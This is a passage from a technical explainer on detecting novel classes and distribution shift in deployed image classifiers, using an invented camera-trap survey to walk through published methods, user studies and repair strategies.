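where the sum covers all the known and new classes and τ controls how sharply the probabilities differ. Suppose τ = 0.1, and an image has similarities of 0.6 to the badger prototype, 0.5 to the fox and 0.7 to a new class. The probabilities are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. This is the ordinary softmax with the missing extra term added.

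Learning a prototype for a class is difficult without labels. ProtoGCD uses the model's own predictions on unlabelled images as provisional labels for further training, so early mistakes can reinforce themselves. To limit this, it assigns a single label only to images with the most confident predictions and uses the full set of probabilities as the target for the others. The share of images given a single label grows during training. Two penalties discourage useless groupings and push the classes apart, and a contrastive loss trains the network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image.

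Most of these methods also require the number of new classes as an input, and Ma and colleagues propose a way to estimate it. Setting the number to one would group raccoon dogs with raccoons, while setting it to five might split the raccoon dogs by time of day.

Background shift is a weak point. Feng and Ge (2025), in *Generalized Category Discovery under Domain Shift*, observe that existing methods often perform worse when the unlabelled images come from a different source. *Generalized Category Discovery via Reciprocal Learning and Class-Wise Distribution Regularization* (2025) lists such shifts as an open challenge, along with the continual arrival of new classes and the methods' need for large amounts of labelled data. In the forest, for example, badgers photographed by new infrared cameras look alike and differ from the training badgers, so they may form a cluster that the method declares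 a new class.

Feng and Ge's remedy uses each image's amplitudes, the strengths of the coarse and fine patterns that compose it. They use differences in amplitude to separate images from familiar and unfamiliar sources, then swap amplitudes between the two groups during training so that the network learns to ignore them. This could help with infrared cameras, which alter the whole picture, but seems less likely to help with mange, which alters only the fox.

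### What to show beside each image

A volunteer who sees only a dark animal in a cropped picture has little information for interpreting it. The group can add a few things, each of which helps rule out a particular mistake.

| Shown with the image | What it helps the volunteer to notice |
|---|---|
| Predicted label and its probability | A confident label that is plainly wrong |
| Nearest training images with that label | That the animal does not look like its supposed class |
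| Nearest training images with other labels | That it is an odd member of another known class |
| Camera, date, time and the uncropped picture | A fogged lens, a new camera or several pictures of one visit |
| Random deployed images from the same camera | That a supposed oddity is normal at that site |

Showing people more information doesn't always help them judge examples correctly. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites one study in which people who saw explanations were less able to spot a model's wrong predictions. In another, showing examples beside the prediction did not improve people's accuracy at classifying text, and in a third, explanations helped novices but made experts perform worse. A volunteer who reads "badger, 97 percent" before looking at the animal may well be swayed by the label. The group can avoid this by asking for the volunteer's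 own answer before revealing the model's label.

It can also mix in images whose species it already knows, including ordinary badgers and hard cases from last season, without marking them. It can then use the answers to measure how often each volunteer is wrong. The known images also give volunteers a reason not to call everything in the queue new.

### Nearest neighbours as an explanation

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025) use nearest neighbours both to compute a novelty score and to explain it. A counterfactual is a slightly altered input that the classifier labels differently from the original. In the simplest version, the counterfactual for class y is the nearest training image that the classifier labels y. The score is the input's average distance to its counterfactuals for all the other classes, divided by the input's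 distance to the mean of the training data. A low average means that the input lies close to the boundaries between classes, which Stoica et al. take as a sign of novelty.

In the ImageNet test, the score's AUROC on the unknown classes most like the known ones was 0.806, barely above the 0.803 of maximum softmax probability. The score did much better on easier collections, such as house numbers. The conservation group may therefore be more interested in the explanation than in the score.

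The demonstration used a network trained only on handwritten digits from 0 to 5. The network labelled an 8 as a 3, but the nearest training 3s did not look much like the 8. Some of the 2s were closer to it in feature space, and they did not look like it either. A person can conclude that the digit belongs to a new class. The network also labelled an oddly written 5 as a 0. The nearest images not labelled 0 were 5s, and they did resemble the input, so it is an unusual member of a known class.

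The distances alone do not separate these two cases, because both digits were closer to another class than to the one predicted. The cases differ in whether a person sees a match, which Stoica and colleagues did not test with people. They say the practical value of the explanations is hard to assess from case studies and leave user studies to future work. The comparison will be harder with a hairless fox, because its nearest relatives in the training data all have fur.

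### Do people recognise new images?

Lee and Wagstaff ran the closest thing to a direct test. They showed people 20 photographs that DEMUD had picked from ten classes of mostly yellow things, such as lemons, daisies and school buses, and asked after each one whether it contained anything that the earlier ones did not. They randomly assigned some people to see only the photographs and others to see two computer-generated pictures as well, one of the content that the earlier photographs could account for and one of what was left over. For a daisy shown after some lemons, the first picture looked like a heap of lemons and the second emphasised the flower's dark centre.

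Of the 280 people who finished, 121 saw explanations and 159 did not. Those who saw explanations chose "not sure" about four times as often as those who did not, though still for only 1.2 percent of the images. Lee and Wagstaff had expected explanations to make people more confident. The two groups were about equally likely to say that an image contained a new type of object.

They differed on particular images. People with explanations were more likely to label as new three photographs of unusual members of a class they had already seen, such as very green bananas. They were less likely to label as new three others that did introduce a new class. Lee and Wagstaff describe the first result as greater sensitivity to novelty within a class. Both changes are undesirable for the conservation group, which wants volunteers to recognise raccoon dogs and to leave hairless foxes with the other foxes.

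People saw the three new classes early in the sequence and the three odd members late, so they may just have needed practice with the explanations. Also, 39 percent of people with explanations gave up, compared with 20 percent of those without, and those who finished were better educated, so the participants with and without explanations were no longer quite comparable. The group should give volunteers a practice round.

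The test differs from the group's task because it used familiar objects, such as school buses, and "new" meant new in the sequence, not absent from a classifier's list. No published study seems to have measured how well people distinguish new classes from unusual examples of known ones when they inspect the inputs ranked most novel.

### Names for groups

Once similar images are together, a program can suggest a name for each cluster. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) trained a single linear layer to convert an ordinary image network's features into those of CLIP. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so the converted features can be compared with any phrase. They found that ImageNet and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs taken in people's homes, differed greatly in their similarity to "indoors". The group could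 test its camera images for similarity to "at night" or "snow" in the same way.

Moayeri and colleagues also turned features into words, using a language model that writes captions for points in CLIP's space. They applied it to the vectors that three classifiers use for their own classes, and people judged that the captions described the right class in over 92 percent of cases. All of these classes were in the classifiers' training data, so the figure does not measure how well such captions would name a group of raccoon dogs, which might be captioned "badgers" or "raccoons".

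A name can also be true of most of a group and still mislead. Suppose a cluster contains 18 raccoon dogs, eight badgers and four foxes, all in the dark, and a language model names it "badgers and other animals foraging at night". The name sounds plausible, so a volunteer in a hurry may move on without looking at the pictures. With no name to rely on, the volunteer would have had to look at them.

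Some tools treat a name as a hypothesis to test. *LADDER* (2024) gives a language model sentences associated with a classifier's behaviour and asks which attributes the classifier may depend on. The language model also writes several descriptions of how each attribute might appear in a picture. LADDER averages the descriptions' positions in the shared space and retrieves the images far from that average, which should lack the attribute. If the attribute is "beside a stream" and the classifier does worse on badgers away from streams, that supports the hypothesis. *VISLIX* (2025) also lets an expert correct the name. One user changed "red bus" to "bus" in a description of a car detector's errors because the colour was unrelated to the errors.

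### How often people draw the right conclusion

A group with a convincing description may still give a false impression of the classifier. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* for slice discovery tools, which sort labelled images into slices, groups of similar-looking images on which a model makes many errors. These tools need correct labels, which the group's deployed images lack, but their users, like the volunteers, look at a set of pictures chosen by a program and say what the pictures have in common.

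The study used everyday photographs and a network that detects the objects in them. Two slice discovery tools, DOMINO and PLANESPOT, each produced four slices for each of five objects, such as giraffes and broccoli. Both cluster the images with a statistical model that accounts for errors as well as appearance. DOMINO uses CLIP's features and the correct labels, while PLANESPOT uses the network's own features and its confidence. As a baseline, Johnson and colleagues made 20 more sets by drawing at random from the images the network got wrong.

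Fifteen computer science students with some experience of machine learning each saw 12 of the 60 sets, without knowing which method had produced them. For each set, they looked at up to 20 images with the errors marked, described a kind of image on which the network does badly, and ticked the images that fitted their description.

Johnson and colleagues then checked the descriptions on other photographs. They used CLIP to find pictures that might fit and confirmed up to 40 by eye. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on the confirmed pictures was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical pictures of the same object. They found the 15 matching pictures they required for 136 of the 180 descriptions.

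| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Average number of images ticked, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PLANESPOT | 49% | 12.8 |
| DOMINO | 73% | 12.9 |

Only DOMINO's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Students found the images easier to describe with either tool, but this ease was a poor guide to whether their descriptions were correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all descriptions based on the two tools.

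These tools can mislead people because they look for errors. Suppose a season has 600 foggy pictures, and the classifier mislabels 60 of them, the same 10 percent as in clear weather. A tool that searches for groups of similar images with many errors may return 20 foggy pictures, 18 of them mislabelled. People who see only those 20 will blame the fog. A novelty ranking can mislead in the same way, because it shows only the foggy pictures with the highest novelty scores.

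The students also disagreed with each other. Three students described each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices, including one they all saw as "broccoli on pizza". For 30 percent of the slices, they gave three different descriptions. The conservation group should therefore have at least two people describe each cluster independently, and look at more images when they disagree.

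The remedy for misleading slices is to collect pictures that fit the description, whether or not the classifier got them wrong. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes a tool that tries to find every example matching a written description. Johnson and colleagues suggest searching for counter-evidence in particular, such as foggy pictures that the classifier labels correctly, because people tend to look for what confirms their idea.

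The study has limits. Its participants were students, and experts might do better with images from their own field, such as a zoologist with animals. Johnson and colleagues could have chosen a threshold other than 20 points, although DOMINO stayed clearly ahead of random errors when they varied it. The photographs CLIP retrieves may also be unrepresentative, because it tends to retrieve pictures with the object in plain view.

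Newer tools have not settled whether people read the examples correctly. *HiBug2* (2025) reports a user study in which all four participants preferred it to its predecessor on every criterion, but people can prefer a tool and still misread its examples. CB-SLICE measures how well its groups match failure groups that the researchers already know, which does not test whether a person can say what a group means.

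### Grouping conversations with a language model

Anthropic uses grouping and naming on a much larger scale to study how people use its language model, Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that summarises this use without anyone having to read the conversations. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation, for example of its topic. A second model turns the summaries into vectors, and k-means groups similar ones. The language model then reads a sample from each cluster, gives the cluster a title and a description, and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about 49 dollars.

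To test the grouping, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and Clio assigned 94 percent to the right broad category. Real conversations are messier, and rare categories are harder to recover than broad ones.

They also used the clusters to examine Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flag conversations that may break its rules. A version of Claude rated each conversation in a random sample from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. Across clusters, the average rating and the share of conversations flagged had a correlation of 0.71 out of a maximum of 1, and the clusters where the two diverged were the useful ones for examining the classifiers.

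Some clusters had low ratings but many flags. They included requests for help with résumés (perhaps because these contain personal details), ordinary programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Other clusters had high ratings but few flags, notably translations of sexually explicit text. The classifiers flagged 31 percent of the conversations in a cluster whose title described unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

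That last figure needs careful reading because the title describes the cluster as a whole, and some of the other 69 percent may have been harmless. Tamkin and colleagues warn that a label may not fit every member of its cluster. They checked the ratings' reliability and then treated them as correct for this comparison, but if the rating model and the classifiers made the same mistake, it would not show up as a disagreement.

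The conservation group could make the same comparison by clustering all 10,000 images, using a vision-language model to suggest a species for each one, and looking first at clusters where the suggestions often differ from the classifier's labels. A cluster that the classifier labels badger and the other model labels raccoon dog would stand out even if its novelty scores were low.

Clio also shows why the group should keep a count of near-copies. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the repetition led investigators to a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic removed after staff reviewed them. Anthropic takes no automatic action based on clusters alone.

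Clustering finds only what occurs often enough to form a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a pattern is absent. In the forest, 200 raccoon dogs might form a cluster, but one escaped raccoon would be grouped with another species.

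## From inspected examples to a diagnosis and a repair

Suppose volunteers have agreed on what each of the 100 top-ranked images shows. Besides the raccoon dogs, they found hairless foxes, foggy pictures and half-hidden deer. The group now has to work out why the classifier gets many of these images wrong and what to change.

### Failing loudly

Ordinary software often stops with an error message when it receives bad input, while a classifier goes on returning labels. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, proposed an early procedure for noticing the problem and judging how serious it is:

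1. Reduce every training and deployed image to a few numbers, such as the classifier's softmax outputs.
2. Test whether these numbers are distributed differently in the two sets, and raise an alarm if they are.
3. Train a domain classifier on half of each set and apply it to the other half. If it does better than chance, rank the deployed images by its confidence that they are deployed, and show the top ones to a person.
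4. Have someone label these images. If the original classifier gets many of them wrong, treat the change as harmful.

Step 3 uses the ranking by d described earlier. Step 2 applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each softmax output separately. For every value z, the test computes the fractions of training and deployed images whose output is below z, then finds the largest gap between the two fractions. With 20 outputs the group runs 20 tests, so it raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025.

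Rabanser and colleagues compared this with other tests and other ways of reducing the images. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, and changed the test images in ten ways. Some changes added noise, some rotated and shifted the images, and one removed images of a single class. The table shows how often the tests detected a change for different numbers of deployed images. The last three rows also use the softmax outputs.

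| Method or share of images altered | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, all tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Domain classifier, all tests | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| 10 percent altered | 11% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50 percent altered | 14% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100 percent altered | 26% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

The softmax outputs worked best overall, and the group already has them. Strong noise was always detected with 10,000 images, but the weakest noise was detected in only 10 percent of tests. Changes that affected a tenth of the images were hard to detect, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that methods for finding individual outliers may suit that case better.

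The raccoon dogs are rarer still, at 2 percent of the deployed images. However unusual their softmax outputs are, they can widen the gap between the two fractions by at most 0.02, and the test needs a gap of about 0.026 with 10,000 images in each set. Even a perfect domain classifier would be only 51 percent accurate. With 10,000 held-out images, that is at the edge of statistical significance, so the classifier would raise an alarm only about half the time. The group should therefore look at the top of the ranking whether or not there has been an alarm.

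Batch tests do much better when the whole stream changes. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to another with the same classes. One network's accuracy fell from 98 to 84 percent. Six scores computed on one image at a time separated the two collections poorly, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. Tests on batches of 16 to 64 images drawn entirely from the new collection generally improved with batch size, and one detected the change consistently even with 16.

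### Rotated objects and handwritten sixes

An alarm needs further investigation because the change it detects may not harm the classifier. In one case, Rabanser and colleagues used COIL-100, which contains photographs of 100 objects from all sides. They used views from 0 to 175 degrees as the training images and views from 180 to 355 degrees as the deployed ones. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer.

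In the other case, the tests detected a difference between MNIST's training and test images, which researchers generally treat as random samples from the same source. Many of the images that the domain classifier ranked highest were sixes, so Rabanser and colleagues subtracted the average test six from the average training six. The training sixes leaned slightly to the right, while the test sixes were more open and centred.

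They then compared the two sets of sixes pixel by pixel. The smallest p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the threshold of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ for 784 pixels. Picking the sixes after seeing the data makes a small p-value easier to get, but multiplying the p-value by ten to account for the ten digits still leaves it far below the threshold. The difference did not harm the classifier. The example is useful because they first formed an explanation by looking at the images, then ran a separate test that could have refuted it.

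Step 4 is less well supported, because accuracy on the top-ranked images can be much higher or lower than accuracy overall. Rabanser and colleagues report that two to three orders of magnitude fewer labels than images are enough for a good approximation of the classifier's accuracy on deployed data, which would mean 10 to 100 labels for the conservation group. But if the night deer from the earlier example fill the top 100 and the classifier labels them correctly, the group will conclude in step 4 that the change is harmless, even though the classifier mislabels all 200 raccoon dogs.

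The NeurIPS reviews of *Failing Loudly* (2019) raised similar doubts. One reviewer found the parts on typical examples and harm the most significant, but said they had too little support to use as they stood. Another called them preliminary and asked for a discussion of when they fail. None of the paper's experiments added a class missing from the training data. Rabanser and colleagues judged for themselves that the top-ranked examples were useful and did not test whether other people could interpret them.

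### Telling harmful from harmless change

A change in the input can be harmless because the classifier ignores the part that changed. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that uses two features and ignores a third. If the third feature changes, a test on the inputs raises an alarm, although the predictions are as good as before. The paper proposes instead comparing how much each feature contributes to the predictions before and after the change. The unused feature contributes nothing in either case, so it causes no alarm.

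Feature contributions can also change without harming the predictions. In another of their examples, the model adds two features, and the features swap ranges. Each now contributes a different amount, but the predictions remain correct as long as the outcome is still the sum of the two.

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested alarms on 14 changes in data, mostly for models that classify rows of a table. They counted a change as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points. A standard test that compares the features of training and deployed data detected most of the harmful changes, but it raised an alarm on nearly every batch in five of the seven harmless changes. In one of these, accuracy had risen by 9.4 points.

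CALD retrains the last part of the model for a few steps to keep labelling a small labelled set correctly while changing the labels it gave to a batch of deployed inputs. If the batch resembles the training data, these goals conflict and the loss on the labelled set stays high. If the batch is very different, the model can meet both goals and the loss falls further. CALD raises an alarm when the loss is lower than in 95 percent of trial runs with familiar batches.

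One version of CALD detected at least 99 percent of the batches in six of the seven harmful cases. In four of the seven harmless cases it raised no alarm at least 76 percent of the time, but in two others it always raised one. These results slightly overstate the method's performance because Nguyen and colleagues used shifted data to help choose a training setting, though they report similar average results with a fixed setting. They also prove that no monitor based on features alone can perfectly separate harmful cases from harmless ones. The change in accuracy depends on how many inputs move into or out of the region where the classifier makes mistakes, and locating that region requires labels.

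They leave inputs from new classes outside the method's scope. Their definition of harm would not suit the conservation group anyway. If the classifier is right on 90 percent of the images of known species, the raccoon dogs lower its overall accuracy by only 1.8 points, to 88.2 percent. By that definition the change is harmless, even though the survey misses every animal of a newly arrived species. The group has to decide which errors matter before it measures harm.

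*WATCH* (2025) tries to diagnose changes in the data as well as raise an alarm. It adapts to mild changes in the inputs and sorts harmful changes into two types: concept shift, where the same inputs now have different labels, and extreme covariate shift, where inputs fall outside the range of the training data. A new rule for labelling cats would be a concept shift. A raccoon dog that looks like nothing in the training data would be an extreme covariate shift, but so would a hairless fox, so someone still has to look at the pictures to tell a new class from an unusual example of a known one. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) notes that none of the recent methods it reviews, including *WATCH*, connects the alarm to a plan for responding.

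Other methods estimate errors without any labels, but their guarantees depend on assumptions about the classifier's confidence that are hard to check. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few correct labels with many labels suggested by another model. In its simplest form, their estimate is

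error rate = U + (T − V)

where U is the classifier's error rate on unlabelled images if the suggested labels are taken as correct, T is its true error rate on a small labelled sample, and V is its error rate on that sample according to the suggested labels.

Suppose a vision-language model suggests a species for every image, and the classifier disagrees with it on 14 percent of them. On 300 random images that people have labelled, the classifier is wrong on 12 percent and disagrees with the model on 15 percent. The estimated error rate across all images is 14 + (12 − 15) = 11 percent. An alarm sounds when the lower confidence limit on the average error since deployment exceeds the upper confidence limit on the original error by more than a chosen tolerance.

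The limit on false alarms holds no matter how bad the suggested labels are, as long as the labelled images are a random sample. The group therefore can't use its top 100 for this purpose. Averaging over the whole period also delays the alarm. If the error rate is 10 percent for nine weeks and then jumps to 30 percent, the average after the tenth week is only 12 percent.

### From a finding to a cause

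An estimate of harm does not show the group what to repair. Several causes can produce similar pictures, so the group should treat each cause as a guess and look for a result that would rule it out.

| Suspected cause | What people notice | What would refute it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| New class | The same unfamiliar animal appears in several separate visits | A zoologist identifies a known species, or the animal turns up in the training data under another name | Collect and label examples, add a class and retrain |
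| Known class in a new form | People can name the species, but the training images of it look different | The training data contain many examples of this form, or the classifier does equally badly on the usual form at the same cameras | Label examples of the new form, add them to the existing class and retrain |
| Sensor or pipeline fault | Pictures of several species have the same defect and come from the same camera, date or software version | The errors continue after someone cleans the lens or processes the original files again | Fix the fault and mark the affected images |
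| Changed labelling rule | The picture looks ordinary, and people agree with each other but not with the classifier | People who relabel old training images without seeing the old labels choose the same labels as before | Write down the current rule, relabel the training images and retrain |
| Ordinary hard case | A known animal is hidden, distant or blurred | The classifier did much better on equally difficult images before deployment | Add hard examples, or send such images to people |

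The group should check for faults first, because reading the camera log takes little work and a fault can look like other causes. For example, a processing error that swaps two colour channels could make every fox look like a new species. The group should also check specifically for changes in the labelling rules, because a new rule doesn't change the pictures or their novelty scores.

Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, measured how much the choice of repair matters. In a flight simulator, a network used camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line and its heading. They either added noise to the images, to imitate a failing camera, or moved the aircraft to an airport missing from the training data. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimates, which was 0.17 before either change.

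| Change | No repair | Retraining on all data equally | Repair meant for the other cause | Repair meant for this cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing camera | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

The right repair was to replace the camera when it was failing, and to retrain with extra weight on recent images at the new airport, where a new camera hardly helped. Retraining on noisy images halved the error from the failing camera but left it well above the error with a working one. Replacing the camera in a simulator removes the noise completely, so the 0.175 is close to guaranteed, and a real repair may work less well.

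To tell the two causes apart, Hindy and colleagues ran one monitor on features of the images and another on features of the network's outputs. In each monitor, a small network guesses whether a sample is recent or old. Every correct guess multiplies a running total by about 1.46, and every wrong guess multiplies it by about 0.54. If nothing has changed, the guesses are right half the time, and the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1 percent. Thirteen correct guesses in a row are enough to reach it. Both monitors eventually reacted to both changes, but the matching monitor reacted first every time. The conservation group could likewise monitor the images from each camera and, separately, the mix of predicted species.

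### The group's hundred images

The table gives an invented tally for the running example.

| What the image shows | Images | Classifier right |
|---|---|---|
| Raccoon dog | 40 | 0 |
| Fox without fur | 18 | 5 |
| Animal behind a fogged lens | 16 | 6 |
| Cat with both wildcat and domestic markings | 6 | 0 |
| Known animal, half hidden | 20 | 12 |

The 40 raccoon dog images come from 22 visits to six cameras, and two zoologists identify the species independently. The group also checks the most similar training images, in case someone had labelled raccoon dogs as badgers. It finds no such errors, so it still treats raccoon dogs as a new class.

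**Hairless foxes.** The zoologists recognise foxes with mange. Only 3 of the 2,000 training images of foxes show the disease. The 18 images are the strangest-looking ones, so the group searches for more hairless foxes without regard to the classifier's labels and finds 30. The classifier is right on 12 of these, compared with 28 of 30 foxes with fur at the same cameras. The missing fur is therefore a plausible cause of the errors.

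All 16 fogged-lens images come from camera 7 in one week of November. The group examines 50 random images from that week and finds 30 errors, compared with 5 in 50 images from the week before. Cleaning the lens will show whether the fog caused the increase.

The classifier labels all six cat images "wildcat", but the volunteers call them domestic cats. When the volunteers relabel 50 old training images of similar cats, they change 45 from "wildcat" to "domestic cat". The labelling instructions changed the previous winter, and nobody updated the training data.

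The classifier is right on 60 percent of the images of half-hidden animals. In held-out images from before deployment, it was right on 61 percent of equally hidden animals. Its accuracy has barely changed, so these are ordinary hard cases.

The classifier is right on only 23 of the 100 images, while its accuracy over the whole season is 88.2 percent. The tally is also a poor guide to which repair would prevent the most errors. The classifier got 60 percent of camera 7's 500 images from the foggy week wrong, or about 300 errors, compared with 200 mislabelled raccoon dogs. But fog accounts for only 16 of the images in the tally, and raccoon dogs account for 40. The group has to count the affected images outside the top 100 before it sets priorities.

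### Splitting up a drop in accuracy

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to measure how much of a drop in performance comes from each of three broad sources:

- familiar inputs that are harder than average have become more common;
- the same kinds of input now have different labels, or the classifier handles them less well for some reason that the inputs do not reveal;
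- inputs that were rare or absent in training have appeared.

Comparing error rates for the same kind of input only makes sense where both datasets contain that kind. The method therefore defines a shared distribution, which gives weight to inputs that are common in both:

p_shared(x) ∝ p_train(x) p_deployed(x) / [p_train(x) + p_deployed(x)]

A domain classifier supplies the weights. With equally large sets, each training image gets the weight d and each deployed image the weight 1 − d, so images that clearly belong to one set count for little. The group then computes four error rates, in this order:

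1. the error on held-out training images;
2. the error on training images, weighted to match the shared distribution;
3. the error on deployed images, weighted in the same way;
4. the error on all deployed images.

The steps from one error rate to the next measure the three sources, and together they add up to the whole drop.

The next table uses a simplified version of the forest, without fog or mange. The new rule for cats raises the error on daytime pictures from 4 to 5 percent.

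| Kind of image | Share of training images | Error in training | Share of deployed images | Error in deployment | Share of shared distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known species by day | 80% | 4% | 65.3% | 5% | 74.4% |
| Known species by night | 20% | 20% | 32.7% | 20% | 25.6% |
| Raccoon dogs | 0 | – | 2% | 100% | 0 |

The four error rates are 7.2, 8.1, 8.8 and 11.8 percent. Harder familiar images account for 0.9 points of the 4.6-point increase, the new rule for 0.7, and images that were rare or absent in training for 3.0. The raccoon dogs cause about 1.8 of those 3.0 points, and the additional night pictures cause the rest. Both fall under the same term, and Cai and colleagues accept that the boundary between the two terms for changed inputs is somewhat arbitrary.

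Inspecting examples shows people what has changed, and the decomposition shows how much each change affects accuracy. People can tell from the 100 images that the rule for cats has changed, but not that this lowers accuracy by less than a point. They also can't tell from the 3.0 points alone that a new species has arrived.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that use census data to predict whether a person has a job. They created or chose the changes, so they knew the correct answers.

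| Change | Harder familiar inputs | Changed labels for similar inputs | Rare or new inputs | Repair | Accuracy before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From West Virginia to Maryland, education unrecorded | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education as a feature | 61% → 70% |
| From people aged 25 or under to everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
| From a sample with too many young people to everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the existing data | 69% → 80% |

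The middle columns are in percentage points, with standard errors of up to about 1.3. In the last case, Cai and colleagues reweighted the data because the training sample contained people of all ages and the term for harder familiar inputs had grown. But the term for rare or new inputs was still the largest, so someone who chose a repair by the largest term alone would have paid for new data. The decomposition narrows the options, but people still need to know how the data were produced.

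They also used it to examine a failed repair, DANN, which trains a network so that its features look the same in training and deployed images. On satellite photographs, DANN reduced the losses from changed features, but the loss from changed labels for similar features rose from about 0 to 5.3 points, so the total hardly improved. For the conservation group, such training could be harmful, because it rewards the network for giving raccoon dogs features that resemble those of known species.

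The choice of features can also hide a new class. If the features place raccoon dogs among the badgers, the shared distribution includes them, and the classifier's errors on them count toward the middle term, as changed labels for similar inputs. A large middle term is therefore not evidence against a new species.

The method needs correct labels for a representative sample of deployed images. With 300 random labels, the standard error of the deployed error rate is about 1.9 percentage points, too large to detect the effect of the cat rule. Reducing it to 0.4 points would take about 6,500 labels. The theory behind the method's confidence intervals also assumes that every kind of input can occur in both sets, which is false when there is a new class.

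### Confirming that a repair worked

Before retraining, the group should set aside some examples of each problem for testing. As before, images from the same visit must stay together. If the new classifier recognises 17 of 20 raccoon dogs from separate visits, its estimated recall is 85 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 62 to 97 percent. That would show an improvement from zero, but not that the new class works well.

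A new class can also cause new mistakes. Suppose the classifier recognises 85 percent of the raccoon dogs but also gives that label to 2 percent of the images of known species. In a season like this one, it would label 170 raccoon dogs correctly and 196 other animals wrongly, so more than half of its raccoon dog labels would be wrong. The group therefore needs to test many images of known species, especially badgers. If the classifier labels none of 600 random images of known species as raccoon dogs, the group can estimate that the false-label rate is below about 0.5 percent.

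Each repair should reduce the errors it was meant to fix. Cleaning the lens should bring the error rate at camera 7 back to its earlier level, and adding images of raccoon dogs to the training data should not change the number of errors caused by fog. If all kinds of error become less common together, something else has probably changed, such as the amount of training data or the difficulty of the test images.

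Comparing this season's error rate with last season's is risky because a mild winter could make the pictures easier to classify. The group should run the old and new classifiers on the same random sample of recent images. Suppose that, in 300 images, the new one corrects 12 of the old one's errors and introduces 3 of its own. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time.

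After that, the group can rank the next season's images with the updated training data. Raccoon dogs should no longer fill the top places, so problems they had crowded out can appear there. The group can use the monitoring method of Zhang and colleagues to detect a later rise in errors, with the repaired classifier's error rate as the new baseline. It still has to label a small random sample in each period, and it should track raccoon dogs separately, because even if the classifier stopped recognising them altogether, its overall error rate could rise by less than 2 percentage points.
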